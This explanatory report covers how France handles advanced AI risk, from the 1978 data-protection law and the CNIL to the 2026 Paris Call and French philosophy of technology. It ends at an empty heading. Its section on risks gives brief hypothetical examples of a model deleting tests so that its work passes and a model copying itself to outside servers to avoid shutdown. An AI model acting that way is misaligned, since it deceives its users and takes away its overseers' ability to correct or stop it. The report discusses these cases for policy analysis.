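# How France approaches the risks of advanced AI

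## What is catastrophic AI risk, and who makes AI policy in France?

French governments have regulated computing since 1978 and have had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. Until 2025 they prioritised rights, sovereignty and innovation by protecting citizens from abuse of their data, building French and European technology to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and helping French companies grow. The idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe had little place in this policy until 2026, when the government made it part of the policy while keeping the older aims.

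In autumn 2026, the French presidency both warned of AI's risks and promoted European AI research. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, the seat of the presidency, where governments and AI companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Macron said that day that AI was advancing fast and posed "real risks to our collective security" (translated in Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The next day, the presidency published a text on children's rights, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026). Three weeks later, it announced a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). One autumn is a short record compared with almost fifty years, and a declaration demands less of a government than a law does.

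### The risks in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. The term would cover an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, but not a recruitment program that unfairly rejects women, which is a serious harm on a smaller scale.

Most of the concern is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Examples include the newest large models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, similarly refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary in 2026, so a rule that refers to "frontier models" covers different systems each year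 unless its drafters fix a threshold.

One danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example by asking it how to make a nerve agent. The Paris Call singled out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, so it can cause harm even when no user means to. For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the model might delete the tests. The damage in this case is small. The worry is that the same kind of failure in a far more capable system, with access to important infrastructure, would do serious damage and be hard to notice.

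Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers before engineers could shut it down. Misalignment can cause loss of control. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a complete English text of the Paris Call, lists loss of control among the risks "arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment".

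These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce misuse by checking who has access to a model and by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Neither measure does much about a misaligned model that the developer uses internally. To address that risk, someone has to test how the model behaves, preferably before release. The governments at Bletchley argued that both risks are worrying because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They warned that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" could follow, whether intended or not.

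### One French word for "safety" and "security"

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which concerns accidents and bad behaviour by the system itself, from AI security, which concerns attackers. The French word *sécurité* covers both. For example, the French version of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is titled *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

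French speakers can distinguish safety from security. The Paris Call opens with a request for AI that is "safe, secure" in English and "sûre, sécurisée" in French. The noun *sûreté* also has a settled technical use in the nuclear industry. In the French environmental code, nuclear *sûreté* means the prevention of accidents and is one part of nuclear *sécurité*, which also includes radiation protection and defence against malicious acts. In AI policy, *sécurité* has remained the usual word for the whole field.

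A French official who speaks of *la sécurité de l'IA* may mean hackers tampering with a model or a model evading its operators, depending on the context. Days after France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington research centre CSIS, Laura Caroli treated the new name as a sign that safety was losing ground. The change would be easy to miss in French, because both names would naturally be translated the same way.

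The word *sécurité* makes French policy harder for outsiders to understand, but it does not explain the policy. Canada's government works in French as well as English, uses *sécurité* in the French name of its AI safety institute, and took up frontier risks early.

### Who decides what

The president sets the direction on defence and diplomacy. Under the constitution he chairs the national defence councils, closed meetings with the ministers and officials concerned, and by custom he speaks for France at summits. On 14 October 2026, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, compared this with the treatment of nuclear weapons and space. But legal duties for companies have to come from parliament or EU law, and Loupia pointed out that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill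 that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), headed by Nicolas Roche, answers to the prime minister. It prepares the defence councils and coordinates security policy across ministries. It also plays a leading role in INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which the government launched in early 2025. According to *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), an article on the French financial news site Boursorama, France is far behind the United States and China in creating models and is trying to gain influence in AI safety by promoting INESIA's expertise.

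The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is part of the SGDSN. It protects the state's networks and helps operators of vital services protect theirs, and its interest in AI stems from this work. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes a scientific day at which INESIA presented work on how AI affects the security of critical information systems. This is security in the narrow English sense, which overlaps with catastrophic risk where an AI-assisted attack could shut down hospitals or a power grid.

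Other offices handle economic policy. The digital ministry, whose title and rank change from one government to the next, manages the national AI strategy and takes part in EU negotiations on digital law. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), a department of the economy ministry that supports French industry and helps prepare the French position on European rules, does much of the staff work. Its officials have good reason to ask what a rule would cost a company such as Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of large models, but less reason to ask what a model might do in the worst case unless another part of the state raises the question.

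The CNIL, the data-protection authority, is independent of the government. Parliament created it in the 1978 law on computing and liberties, and it can inspect organisations, order them to change their practices and fine them. Its power over AI comes from its power over personal data, so it can examine whether a developer had the right to train a model on people's messages or photographs, but it is largely outside its remit to assess whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon.

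Two other bodies provide expertise but have no power to regulate. At OPECST, parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, deputies and senators hold hearings and write reports for their colleagues. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, employs many of the state's computer scientists and coordinates research under the national AI strategy.

Before INESIA, none of these institutions had catastrophic AI risk as its main task, and none was clearly responsible for addressing loss of control. Each dealt with AI under an existing mandate, whether for personal data, industrial growth or network defence.

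### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, French officials attended the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and researchers. France was among the 28 countries, including the United States and China, that backed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop policies in response, including safety tests and better public-sector research capacity.

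The British government told the UK Parliament that the summit also resulted in a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the launch of what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute.

The declaration was easy for France to sign. It set no limits on what companies could build and did not require any testing. Governments could respond according to "national circumstances" and agreed to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The text put human rights, privacy and fairness before frontier risks, and it included every established French priority. By signing, the French state still accepted the vocabulary of catastrophic harm and loss of control, three years before the Paris Call. Those ideas stayed at the edge of domestic policy even though some people in government knew about them.

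The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, went further on safety while broadening the agenda. Leaders of ten countries, including France, and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and have them share research. They also looked forward to a third summit, which opened in Paris nine months later and was already called the "AI Action Summit", without the word "safety" in its title.

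On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). France signed again, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without adequate safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave help with building biological or chemical weapons as an example. This commitment was more demanding than anything in the Bletchley text because outsiders can check a model against a threshold, but the ministers had not yet set any thresholds.

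The firmest promise came from sixteen companies, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Each agreed to publish how it assessed the risks of its models, which risks it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, but the thresholds were due before the next summit, so France would host the meeting at which others could ask whether the companies had kept their word.

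### Timeline

- **6 January 1978:** France adopts the law on computing and liberties, which creates the CNIL.
- **2002:** The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy publishes *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, on how to take disasters seriously before they happen.
- **March 2017:** OPECST publishes a report on AI.
- **March 2018:** The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivers a report on AI, and Macron announces a national strategy.
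- **April 2021:** The defence ministry's ethics committee gives its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons.
- **1–2 November 2023:** France joins the Bletchley Declaration.
- **November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy resist binding EU rules for the general-purpose models that underlie other AI products.
- **March 2024:** A government-appointed AI commission reports to Macron.
- **21–22 May 2024:** France signs the leaders' and ministers' texts in Seoul.
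- **November 2024:** OPECST publishes a report on generative AI.
- **Early 2025:** The government launches INESIA.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **2026:** The G7 group of large economies holds a meeting on AI at Evian, in France.
- **September 2026:** Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission ask for mandatory testing of frontier models in the Call for Control.
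- **23 September 2026:** The UN Security Council meets on AI, part of what Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presents as an unprecedented sequence of events there.
- **14 October 2026:** Macron devotes a defence council to AI.
- **9 November 2026:** Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.
- **2 December 2026:** The Élysée announces the EFAI research initiative.

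## How did France come to treat computing as a question of rights?

French law on computing grew out of a dispute over state files in 1974. The national statistics institute, INSEE, was moving its population register onto computers, and every entry carried a personal identification number. The project was called SAFARI (*Système automatisé pour les fichiers administratifs et le répertoire des individus*). According to DRANE Lyon's *Bref historique de la protection des données en France*, the government wanted to be able to identify every citizen by linking all the administration's files. If every agency had used the same number, an official could have combined a person's tax records with their police or health insurance records.

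On 21 March 1974, *Le Monde* published an article by Philippe Boucher titled "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"). Few readers had ever used a computer. According to an official report on Vie publique, the government's information site, people saw computers as a way for the administration to control the public, especially in taxation and policing. The number was also troubling because French statisticians had devised it under the wartime Vichy regime. Vitalis wrote in *Informatique et liberté* that the secrecy around the new register did nothing to calm these fears.

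The government retreated quickly. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, stopped ministries from linking their files without his permission. SAFARI was renamed the "directory for the identification of natural persons", and a decree of 8 November 1974 set up a commission on computing and liberties. Earlier expert groups had worked in private, but Vitalis noted that this one worked in public and published its conclusions in September 1975.

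In the first chapter of its report, the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few existing infringements of liberty and expected the main risks to come later. French institutions therefore acted on a forecast, legislating against a danger that had hardly materialised, but the danger they had in mind was a state that knew too much about its citizens.

### The law of 1978

Parliament adopted the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), on 21 December 1977, and it became law on 6 January 1978. The deputy Jean Foyer steered it through, according to PATSTEC, a programme that preserves France's scientific heritage. Support for such a law extended well beyond the governing majority. A document before the Sénat in the same session, which drew on the Communist Party's 1975 declaration of liberties, called for safeguards against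 the abuse of personal files while encouraging wider use of computing.

Article 1 states that computing "must be at the service of every citizen". It must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy, or individual or public liberties, and it must be developed through international cooperation. Read alone, the article could cover almost any danger from a computer, including a catastrophe. The duties that followed were much narrower. They applied to information about identifiable people, so a computer system that held none fell outside most of the law.

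The new CNIL had seventeen members, drawn largely from parliament and the highest courts. It had to report each year to the president and parliament, and its *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) presented its early work. Its strongest power at first was over the state. A ministry that wanted to create a file on people generally had to ask for the CNIL's opinion first, and could override an unfavourable one only with the approval of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. France therefore had a form of pre-deployment review for personal files decades before anyone proposed one for frontier models. Parliament weakened this power in 2004, and EU law later replaced most prior checks with a requirement that organisations assess their own risks.

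### Decisions by machine alone

Two articles of the 1978 law dealt with automated judgments about people, which are closer to AI. Under Article 2, courts could not base any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Administrations and companies could use a profile for such assessments, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

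The idea entered European law through the data-protection directive of 1995, and then through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

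The CNIL therefore already had rules it could apply when machine learning became a public concern in the 2010s. In its 2016 paper on big data, *Rapport présenté en séance plénière*, it said that the control of algorithms was not new to it, and cited the articles of the 1978 law that then contained these rights. It soon used these rules against the education ministry. An algorithm called Admission post-bac (APB) assigned school leavers to university courses, and for some oversubscribed courses it determined who got a place without any human assessment. The CNIL's *Bilan d'activité 2017* lists a formal notice over APB on 28 September 2017, in which the CNIL told the ministry to stop relying on the algorithm alone and to explain better to applicants how it worked. The government replaced APB with a new system the following year.

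### What "keeping the upper hand" meant in 2017

A 2016 law gave the CNIL the task of leading public discussion on the ethics of digital technology. The CNIL spent much of 2017 debating algorithms with associations, companies and think tanks, and published its conclusions on 15 December. *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, the English summary, presents two founding principles. The first is fairness (*loyauté* in French), which means that an algorithm should not work against the interests of its users or of society. The second is "continued attention and vigilance", which means that everyone from the designer to the user should keep questioning a system whose effects may change or surprise them.

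The CNIL feared that people would trust a machine too readily and that no one would answer for its decisions, although the title sounds like a warning about loss of control. Its chair, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, wanted AI to strengthen humans "instead of supplanting them" and called for transparency and responsibility. A doctor who follows a program's diagnosis without thinking has lost the upper hand in the CNIL's sense, even though the program works as its designers intended and anyone can switch it off. Vigilance would also help against a misaligned model, because it requires people to look for unexpected behaviour, but it would not be enough if the model could hide that behaviour or resist correction.

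The CNIL also proposed a national platform for auditing algorithms, and its *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* presents the debate as a contribution to Cédric Villani's mission on national AI strategy. Specialists could already see the limits of the existing law. In March 2018, the French statistical society published slides (SFdS, 2018) with a grid of personal and non-personal data against individual and collective effects, under the heading "Un encadrement limité" ("a limited framework"). The slides recommend extending the principles of fairness and vigilance, which would not bind anyone until parliament or the EU turned them into legal duties.

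### The CNIL and modern AI

In April 2024, the CNIL published its first recommendations on developing AI systems, and added more in 2025. They apply the GDPR to each stage of a developer's work. The developer has to define a purpose, find a legal basis for using the data, leave out personal data that training does not need, decide how long to keep the rest and assess the risks to the people concerned. Defining a purpose is difficult for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The CNIL therefore accepts a description of the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities, and suggests as good practice that developers identify the riskiest capabilities. Safety researchers ask for something similar, but the CNIL's aim is still to protect personal data.

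Later recommendations dealt with data that developers collect from the web and with models that memorise parts of their training data. If someone could extract a real person's details from a model by reasonable means, the model may fall under the GDPR, so the CNIL expects developers to test for this. The problem is harder with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Many models can be built from a single one by Mistral or Meta, and in 2026 the CNIL updated a tool that traces how such models descend from one another. The tool is meant to help people exercise their rights when a model has memorised their data. It could also help an investigator find the descendants of a model with a dangerous capability.

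The EU AI Act adds a second set of rules, and the CNIL is only partly responsible for them. For high-risk uses in policing, border control and the courts, the Act requires member states to choose a data-protection authority or an equally independent body as supervisor. The French government's plan of September 2025 divided supervision among several authorities and gave the CNIL much of the work on biometrics, emotion recognition at work and police uses, subject to legislation. The Act's transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content have applied since 2 August 2026 (Wery, *Intelligence artificielle : à partir du 2 août 2026, la transparence devient obligatoire*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most powerful models and gained the power to check them that same day, according to 24matins' *AI Act : l’Union européenne obtient enfin de vrais leviers*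 (2026).

### A benefit refused and a weapon designed

Suppose a mother applies for housing benefit. A program compares her income, address and past claims with those of other claimants, gives her a high fraud score and rejects her application without any official looking at the file.

The program used data about an identifiable person and made a decision with legal effects for her, so Article 22 applies. French law allows administrations to automate some individual decisions, but they must tell the person that an algorithm was involved and be able to explain how it worked in her case. In 2018, the Constitutional Council added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control. If the benefits office relied solely on such an algorithm, or could not explain the score, its refusal would be unlawful. The mother can challenge it in court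 or complain to the CNIL. The CNIL's page *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* links to guidance on having an automated decision checked.

The office might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score relies heavily on it. A careful human review would still take the case outside Article 22, even if the reviewer usually reached the same result as the machine.

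Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model and asks it how to make and spread a nerve agent. The model learned chemistry from textbooks and scientific papers. It makes no decision about anyone, and the future victims may not appear in its training data. Some of the papers carry their authors' names, which are personal data, but deleting the names would leave the chemistry intact. The CNIL would therefore have almost no grounds to intervene.

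French criminal law already prohibits making chemical weapons, so the man commits a crime once he acts on the answer. The gap in the law concerns the developer, who released a model that could help him. If he had used an online service instead, data-protection law would have protected his conversations. A company can scan conversations for signs of an attack, but it needs a legal basis and must limit what it collects and keeps.

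### Are enforceable duties enough?

The best defence of the rights approach is that its duties can be enforced now. The CNIL can act on the mother's complaint without anyone having to argue that AI will become more powerful or explain how machines might escape control. It issued 38 sanctions under its simplified procedure between June 2026 and its announcement that autumn. The CNIL's *Cookies et application mobile* records that it also imposed fines of €7 million on two companies in the Fnac Darty retail group after a complaint about a mobile app. By contrast, the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 faced no fine if they broke them.

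These figures are better evidence that the CNIL is active than that it can control AI. The simplified procedure is for cases without particular legal difficulty, and the Fnac case was about cookies and an app. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition service from photographs it had collected online, was a better test of that control. The CNIL fined it €20 million in October 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis. In 2023 the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The duty was clear and the fine was heavy, but Clearview could still ignore both because it had no office in France.

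Critics' deeper objection is that the approach looks for an individual whose rights have been infringed, whereas a catastrophe may harm millions of people whom nobody could have identified beforehand. A complaint after the event would come too late. Defenders can reply that the CNIL also uses preventive methods, such as impact assessments and tests for extractable data, and that the original law required review before the state created a file. But the CNIL would need different experts and new legal powers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

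### Protecting children from AI

President Macron's proposals in November 2026 show that the protective approach remains strong. On the day governments and companies agreed on the Paris Call, he told the newspaper *Les Echos* that where certain uses of AI put children at risk, "it must be banned". Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children* reported the interview, in which he also divided the dangers of AI into three categories, now including frontier risks but still starting with children: "our children, democratic security, and major national security issues".

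The next day, Macron received a report from an expert commission that the digital minister had requested in February. Two psychiatrists and an AI researcher chaired the commission, which held 55 hearings, according to the summary in the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*. The experts warned of emotional dependence on chatbots, weaker thinking skills, sexual deepfakes and manipulation during elections. Their 18 recommendations included strict limits on flattery and human-like behaviour, and a risk assessment before any generative AI product for the general public reaches the market, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). The experts designed this assessment around psychological and social harm, though an assessment of that kind could also cover help with weapons.

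Some of the evidence was thin. The summary cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) finding that using chatbots for writing reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA : la « pré-certification » annoncée n'est pas dans la charte* (2026), an article in an entirely AI-produced newspaper, pointed out that the figure was the largest difference in signalling between brain areas in a study of 54 adults in Boston. The study included no children and did not measure mental ability. Weak evidence on one point does not refute the case for protecting children, but it suggests that French leaders will act on a risk before the science is settled when the risk fits a familiar idea of protection.

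Macron had also said that companies would accept "pre-audit and pre-certification" before their models reached children. The charter the Élysée published on 10 November contains common principles, a commitment to independent research and an annex on evaluation methods. According to Le Courrier de France, the charter never mentions certification and leaves testing before release to the companies, "where relevant". OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* confirms that the company signed the charter and pledged $2 million for research. Because the charter is voluntary, a parent whose child is harmed cannot enforce it as the mother in the benefits case can enforce Article 22. Even for children, the government still has to turn its promise of protection into a legal duty.

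## What did French thinkers say about technology and disaster?

French philosophers have been writing since the 1950s about the danger that technology could reshape or destroy a whole society. This is a larger danger than the one the CNIL deals with, which is harm to identifiable people from particular systems. Few of the philosophers had AI in mind, and the French book that dealt most directly with fears of an AI takeover, published in 2017, called the idea a myth.

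### Does technology grow by its own logic?

Jacques Ellul, who taught the history of law in Bordeaux, was the most pessimistic of these thinkers. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) wrote about "technique". The P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition: "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in all areas of life. The term covers much more than machines, including assembly lines, advertising campaigns and well-run tax offices.

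Ellul had two main reasons for thinking that technique grows by its own logic. First, once engineers can show that one method is more efficient than the others, nobody really chooses between them, because a company or army that keeps a slower method loses to its rivals. Second, each technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. Cars produce traffic jams, which require traffic lights and then computers to time the lights. People make each of these decisions without choosing the overall result. Ellul thought that the ancient Greeks had resisted technique. Their rejection of it was "a deliberate, positive activity" that required self-mastery, and he saw little sign of this in modern societies.

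Ellul's argument fits a race between AI companies, each of which might prefer to go slower but fears that the others won't. Azaïs, however, draws on Ellul in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* to dismiss a robot uprising against humanity as fantasy. He worries that people who break their thinking into tasks for a computer will come to behave like machines.

Ellul's claim is also too strong. Governments have banned human reproductive cloning, and most have renounced biological weapons, although both work or could be made to work. Competition makes it difficult to refuse a technology, but these cases suggest that governments can still do so.

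The philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in his 1958 thesis on technical objects that people felt alienated from machines because they did not understand them. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, he attacked contemporary culture as a "system of defence against technics". He thought educated people knew how to look at a painting but not at an engine, so they treated machines either as mere tools or as threatening robots. He believed the robots people feared were imaginary.

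Simondon also thought Marx's account of alienation was incomplete. Barthélémy (2012) explains in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon* that Marxists traced alienation to the private ownership of factories, while Simondon saw a deeper alienation that was "physical and mental". Workers who took over their factory would still be alienated if they spent the day feeding a machine they did not understand. His remedy was technical education. He compared the ideal relationship between people and machines to that between a conductor and an orchestra, with people coordinating machines that remain open to adjustment.

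This remedy works only if someone can understand the machine. A mechanic can take an engine apart and explain every piece, but the governments at Bletchley accepted that nobody fully understands frontier models, including the people who build them. Simondon's view is a good argument for research into how models work, but it gives less guidance on what to do with a powerful model before anyone understands it.

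### Accidents, poisons and remedies

Paul Virilio, an urban planner and philosopher, argued in *The Museum of Accidents* that "to innovate the vessel was already to innovate the shipwreck". He made the same point about trains and derailments, aircraft and air crashes, and electricity and electrocution. In his view, an inventor creates the accident along with the technology, whereas people usually think of an accident as an interruption of the technology's normal working. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018) quotes him as saying more generally, "Every technology carries its own negativity." He wanted museums to exhibit accidents alongside inventions, and in 2002 the Fondation Cartier in Paris held an exhibition based on the idea.

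Virilio also foresaw a "general accident", a failure in a network connecting the whole world that, unlike a shipwreck, could hit everyone at the same time. Few French ideas about technology from the late twentieth century come closer to catastrophic AI risk. Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck* applies his thinking to AI and asks which future accidents people are overlooking in their excitement. But Virilio had no method for working out which accident a new technology would bring or how likely it was, so a regulator who read him would know to expect one but not how much to prepare.

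Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, described technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word meaning both poison and remedy. He took the idea from Jacques Derrida's reading of Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian god presents writing as an aid to memory and a king replies that it will make people forgetful. Stiegler thought both were right, and that every technology can help and harm in this way. Humans have always thought with the help of external things such as notches on a bone, books and now computers, so there is no purely natural state to return to. The effect of these tools depends on how a society looks after them. Satellite navigation, for example, can teach drivers about a city or destroy their sense of direction.

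Stiegler wrote at length about automation and called the loss of knowledge it causes "proletarianisation". The CNIL has a similar fear, that a doctor will stop thinking and follow the program. Stiegler's account suits dangers that build up slowly, because people can notice the harm and change how they use the technology. That is much harder if the first serious disaster could leave no chance to recover.

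### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who trained as an engineer and taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, studied catastrophe. His theory, *catastrophisme éclairé* or "enlightened doomsaying", begins with the fact that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. His example in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* is global warming, which scientists had announced more than 25 years earlier with little effect. He denies that uncertainty explains the delay, and says that about half of the uncertainty in temperature forecasts comes from not knowing what people will do about emissions.

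Dupuy illustrates the problem with a story by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them they have. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prediction "may become false".

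The theory explains why Noah's trick might work. In the ordinary view of time, which Dupuy calls "occurring time", the future branches like a tree. A disaster is one possible branch, and prevention means taking another. But a branch nobody has yet taken doesn't feel real. In a 2005 paper, Dupuy quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". If prevention succeeds, the disaster never happens, and the effort looks wasted afterwards.

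Dupuy therefore proposes a second view, "projected time", in which people treat the future as fixed. They imagine themselves after the disaster, look back at the present and act on what they see. Time forms a loop, because the future they expect shapes the actions that produce it.

Such a loop can work when the future is attractive. Dupuy's example is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners consulted industry and unions until they had a picture of the future economy that people wanted and found credible enough to invest as if it would happen. Their investment tended to make it happen. Dupuy calls such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that people's reactions to it bring about the future it describes.

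### Would success make the prophecy false?

A disaster seems to have no fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when people hear and believe it. If a prophet predicts a catastrophe and people respond by preventing it, the forecast is wrong. If the prophet predicts no catastrophe and everybody relaxes, the catastrophe happens and the forecast is wrong again. A prophet of doom must therefore either fail to prevent the disaster or turn out to have been wrong.

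Dupuy accepts that the simple version of his theory refutes itself, so he adds a qualification. People should coordinate on an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". The fixed future then contains the catastrophe with a very small weight, ε, which is also the probability that the warning fails. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to frighten anyone, and the warning would stop working. Dupuy compares the fixed future to a superposition in quantum mechanics, in which both outcomes are present at once, and insists that they are not two branches of a tree.

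Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, illustrates this with the near misses of the Cold War. The superpowers came very close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence had not worked and "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people, because they kept the danger of nuclear war vivid without war breaking out.

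The reply removes the contradiction but requires a strange metaphysics. It also isn't entirely consistent, since Dupuy treats ε as a probability in 2005 but argues in 2020 that probabilities cannot express this kind of uncertainty. A reader who keeps the ordinary view of time can get much of the same benefit by saying that a disaster will probably happen unless people act, and that some risk will remain even if they do. Dupuy himself mentions Bison Futé, the French traffic service, which announces jams so that drivers will travel at other times, and people don't accuse it of being wrong when the roads are clear as a result.

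So his case depends on the psychological claim that conditional warnings do not move people when the disaster is on a scale they have never seen. He supports it with examples, including Primo Levi's account of Jews who could not believe in the extermination camps even as they arrived at one. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer is a counterexample. Governments agreed to it after scientists told them what would happen if they did nothing, and no one had to treat the loss of the ozone layer as fate.

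Doomsaying can also produce despair. Dupuy harshly criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote that collapse was certain around 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such talk makes collapse more likely, because people won't act if they think nothing can be done. He also complains that these writers credit him with the view that people should regard disaster as certain. The future he calls "necessary" still depends on what people do now. This distinction is subtle, and a minister would have a hard time explaining it to the public.

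Dupuy's main examples were climate change and nuclear war, but he also wrote about machines. His 2005 paper opens with warnings from the British astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the century, and the American computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The new technology that Dupuy examined in detail was nanotechnology, in *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005).

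### The precautionary principle

One idea about catastrophe, the precautionary principle, entered the French constitution in 2005, when parliament added an Environment Charter. The charter's preamble links "the future and very existence of humanity" to its natural surroundings (Journal officiel de la République française, *Loi constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005*, 2005). Under Article 5, the principle applies when damage is uncertain given current scientific knowledge but could affect the environment seriously and irreversibly. Public authorities must then assess the risks and adopt provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

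Much of this would suit frontier AI, because the experts disagree, the harm could be irreversible, and Article 5 requires the authorities to act before the science is settled. But the article concerns damage to the environment. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent, or escaped its operators' control and disabled a power grid, the damage would fall mainly on people and infrastructure. In 2013, the Conseil d'État stretched the article a little by accepting that it could cover a suspected health risk from a high-voltage power line, but even there the harm would have reached people through their surroundings. Article 5 might apply to pollution from a data centre, or to an AI-designed organism that threatened an ecosystem, but it does not give the state a general duty to take precautions with AI.

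Extending the precautionary principle would have been politically difficult. An Assemblée nationale report presented Article 5 as a strictly defined regime for exceptional use. Some senators worried that the principle already had too much effect. In 2014, they proposed amending the constitution to say that precaution was also "a principle of innovation", as the Sénat's *Tableau comparatif* shows.

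Dupuy criticised the precautionary principle from the opposite side. He wrote in a footnote that the draft Charter broke all records for conceptual confusion, because it contrasted uncertain damage with a "certain risk" of damage. That wording did not survive into Article 5, but his deeper objections were to the principle itself. It assumes that more research will reduce the uncertainty. Dupuy thinks some uncertainty is permanent, because complex systems have tipping points that are discovered too late and because nobody can predict today what people will discover tomorrow. He also thinks the principle is wrong about why people fail to act, which he attributes to disbelief. He cites a finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is right, officials would be slow to take loss of control over AI seriously until someone gave them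 a test or a safeguard.

### The critics of AI prophecy

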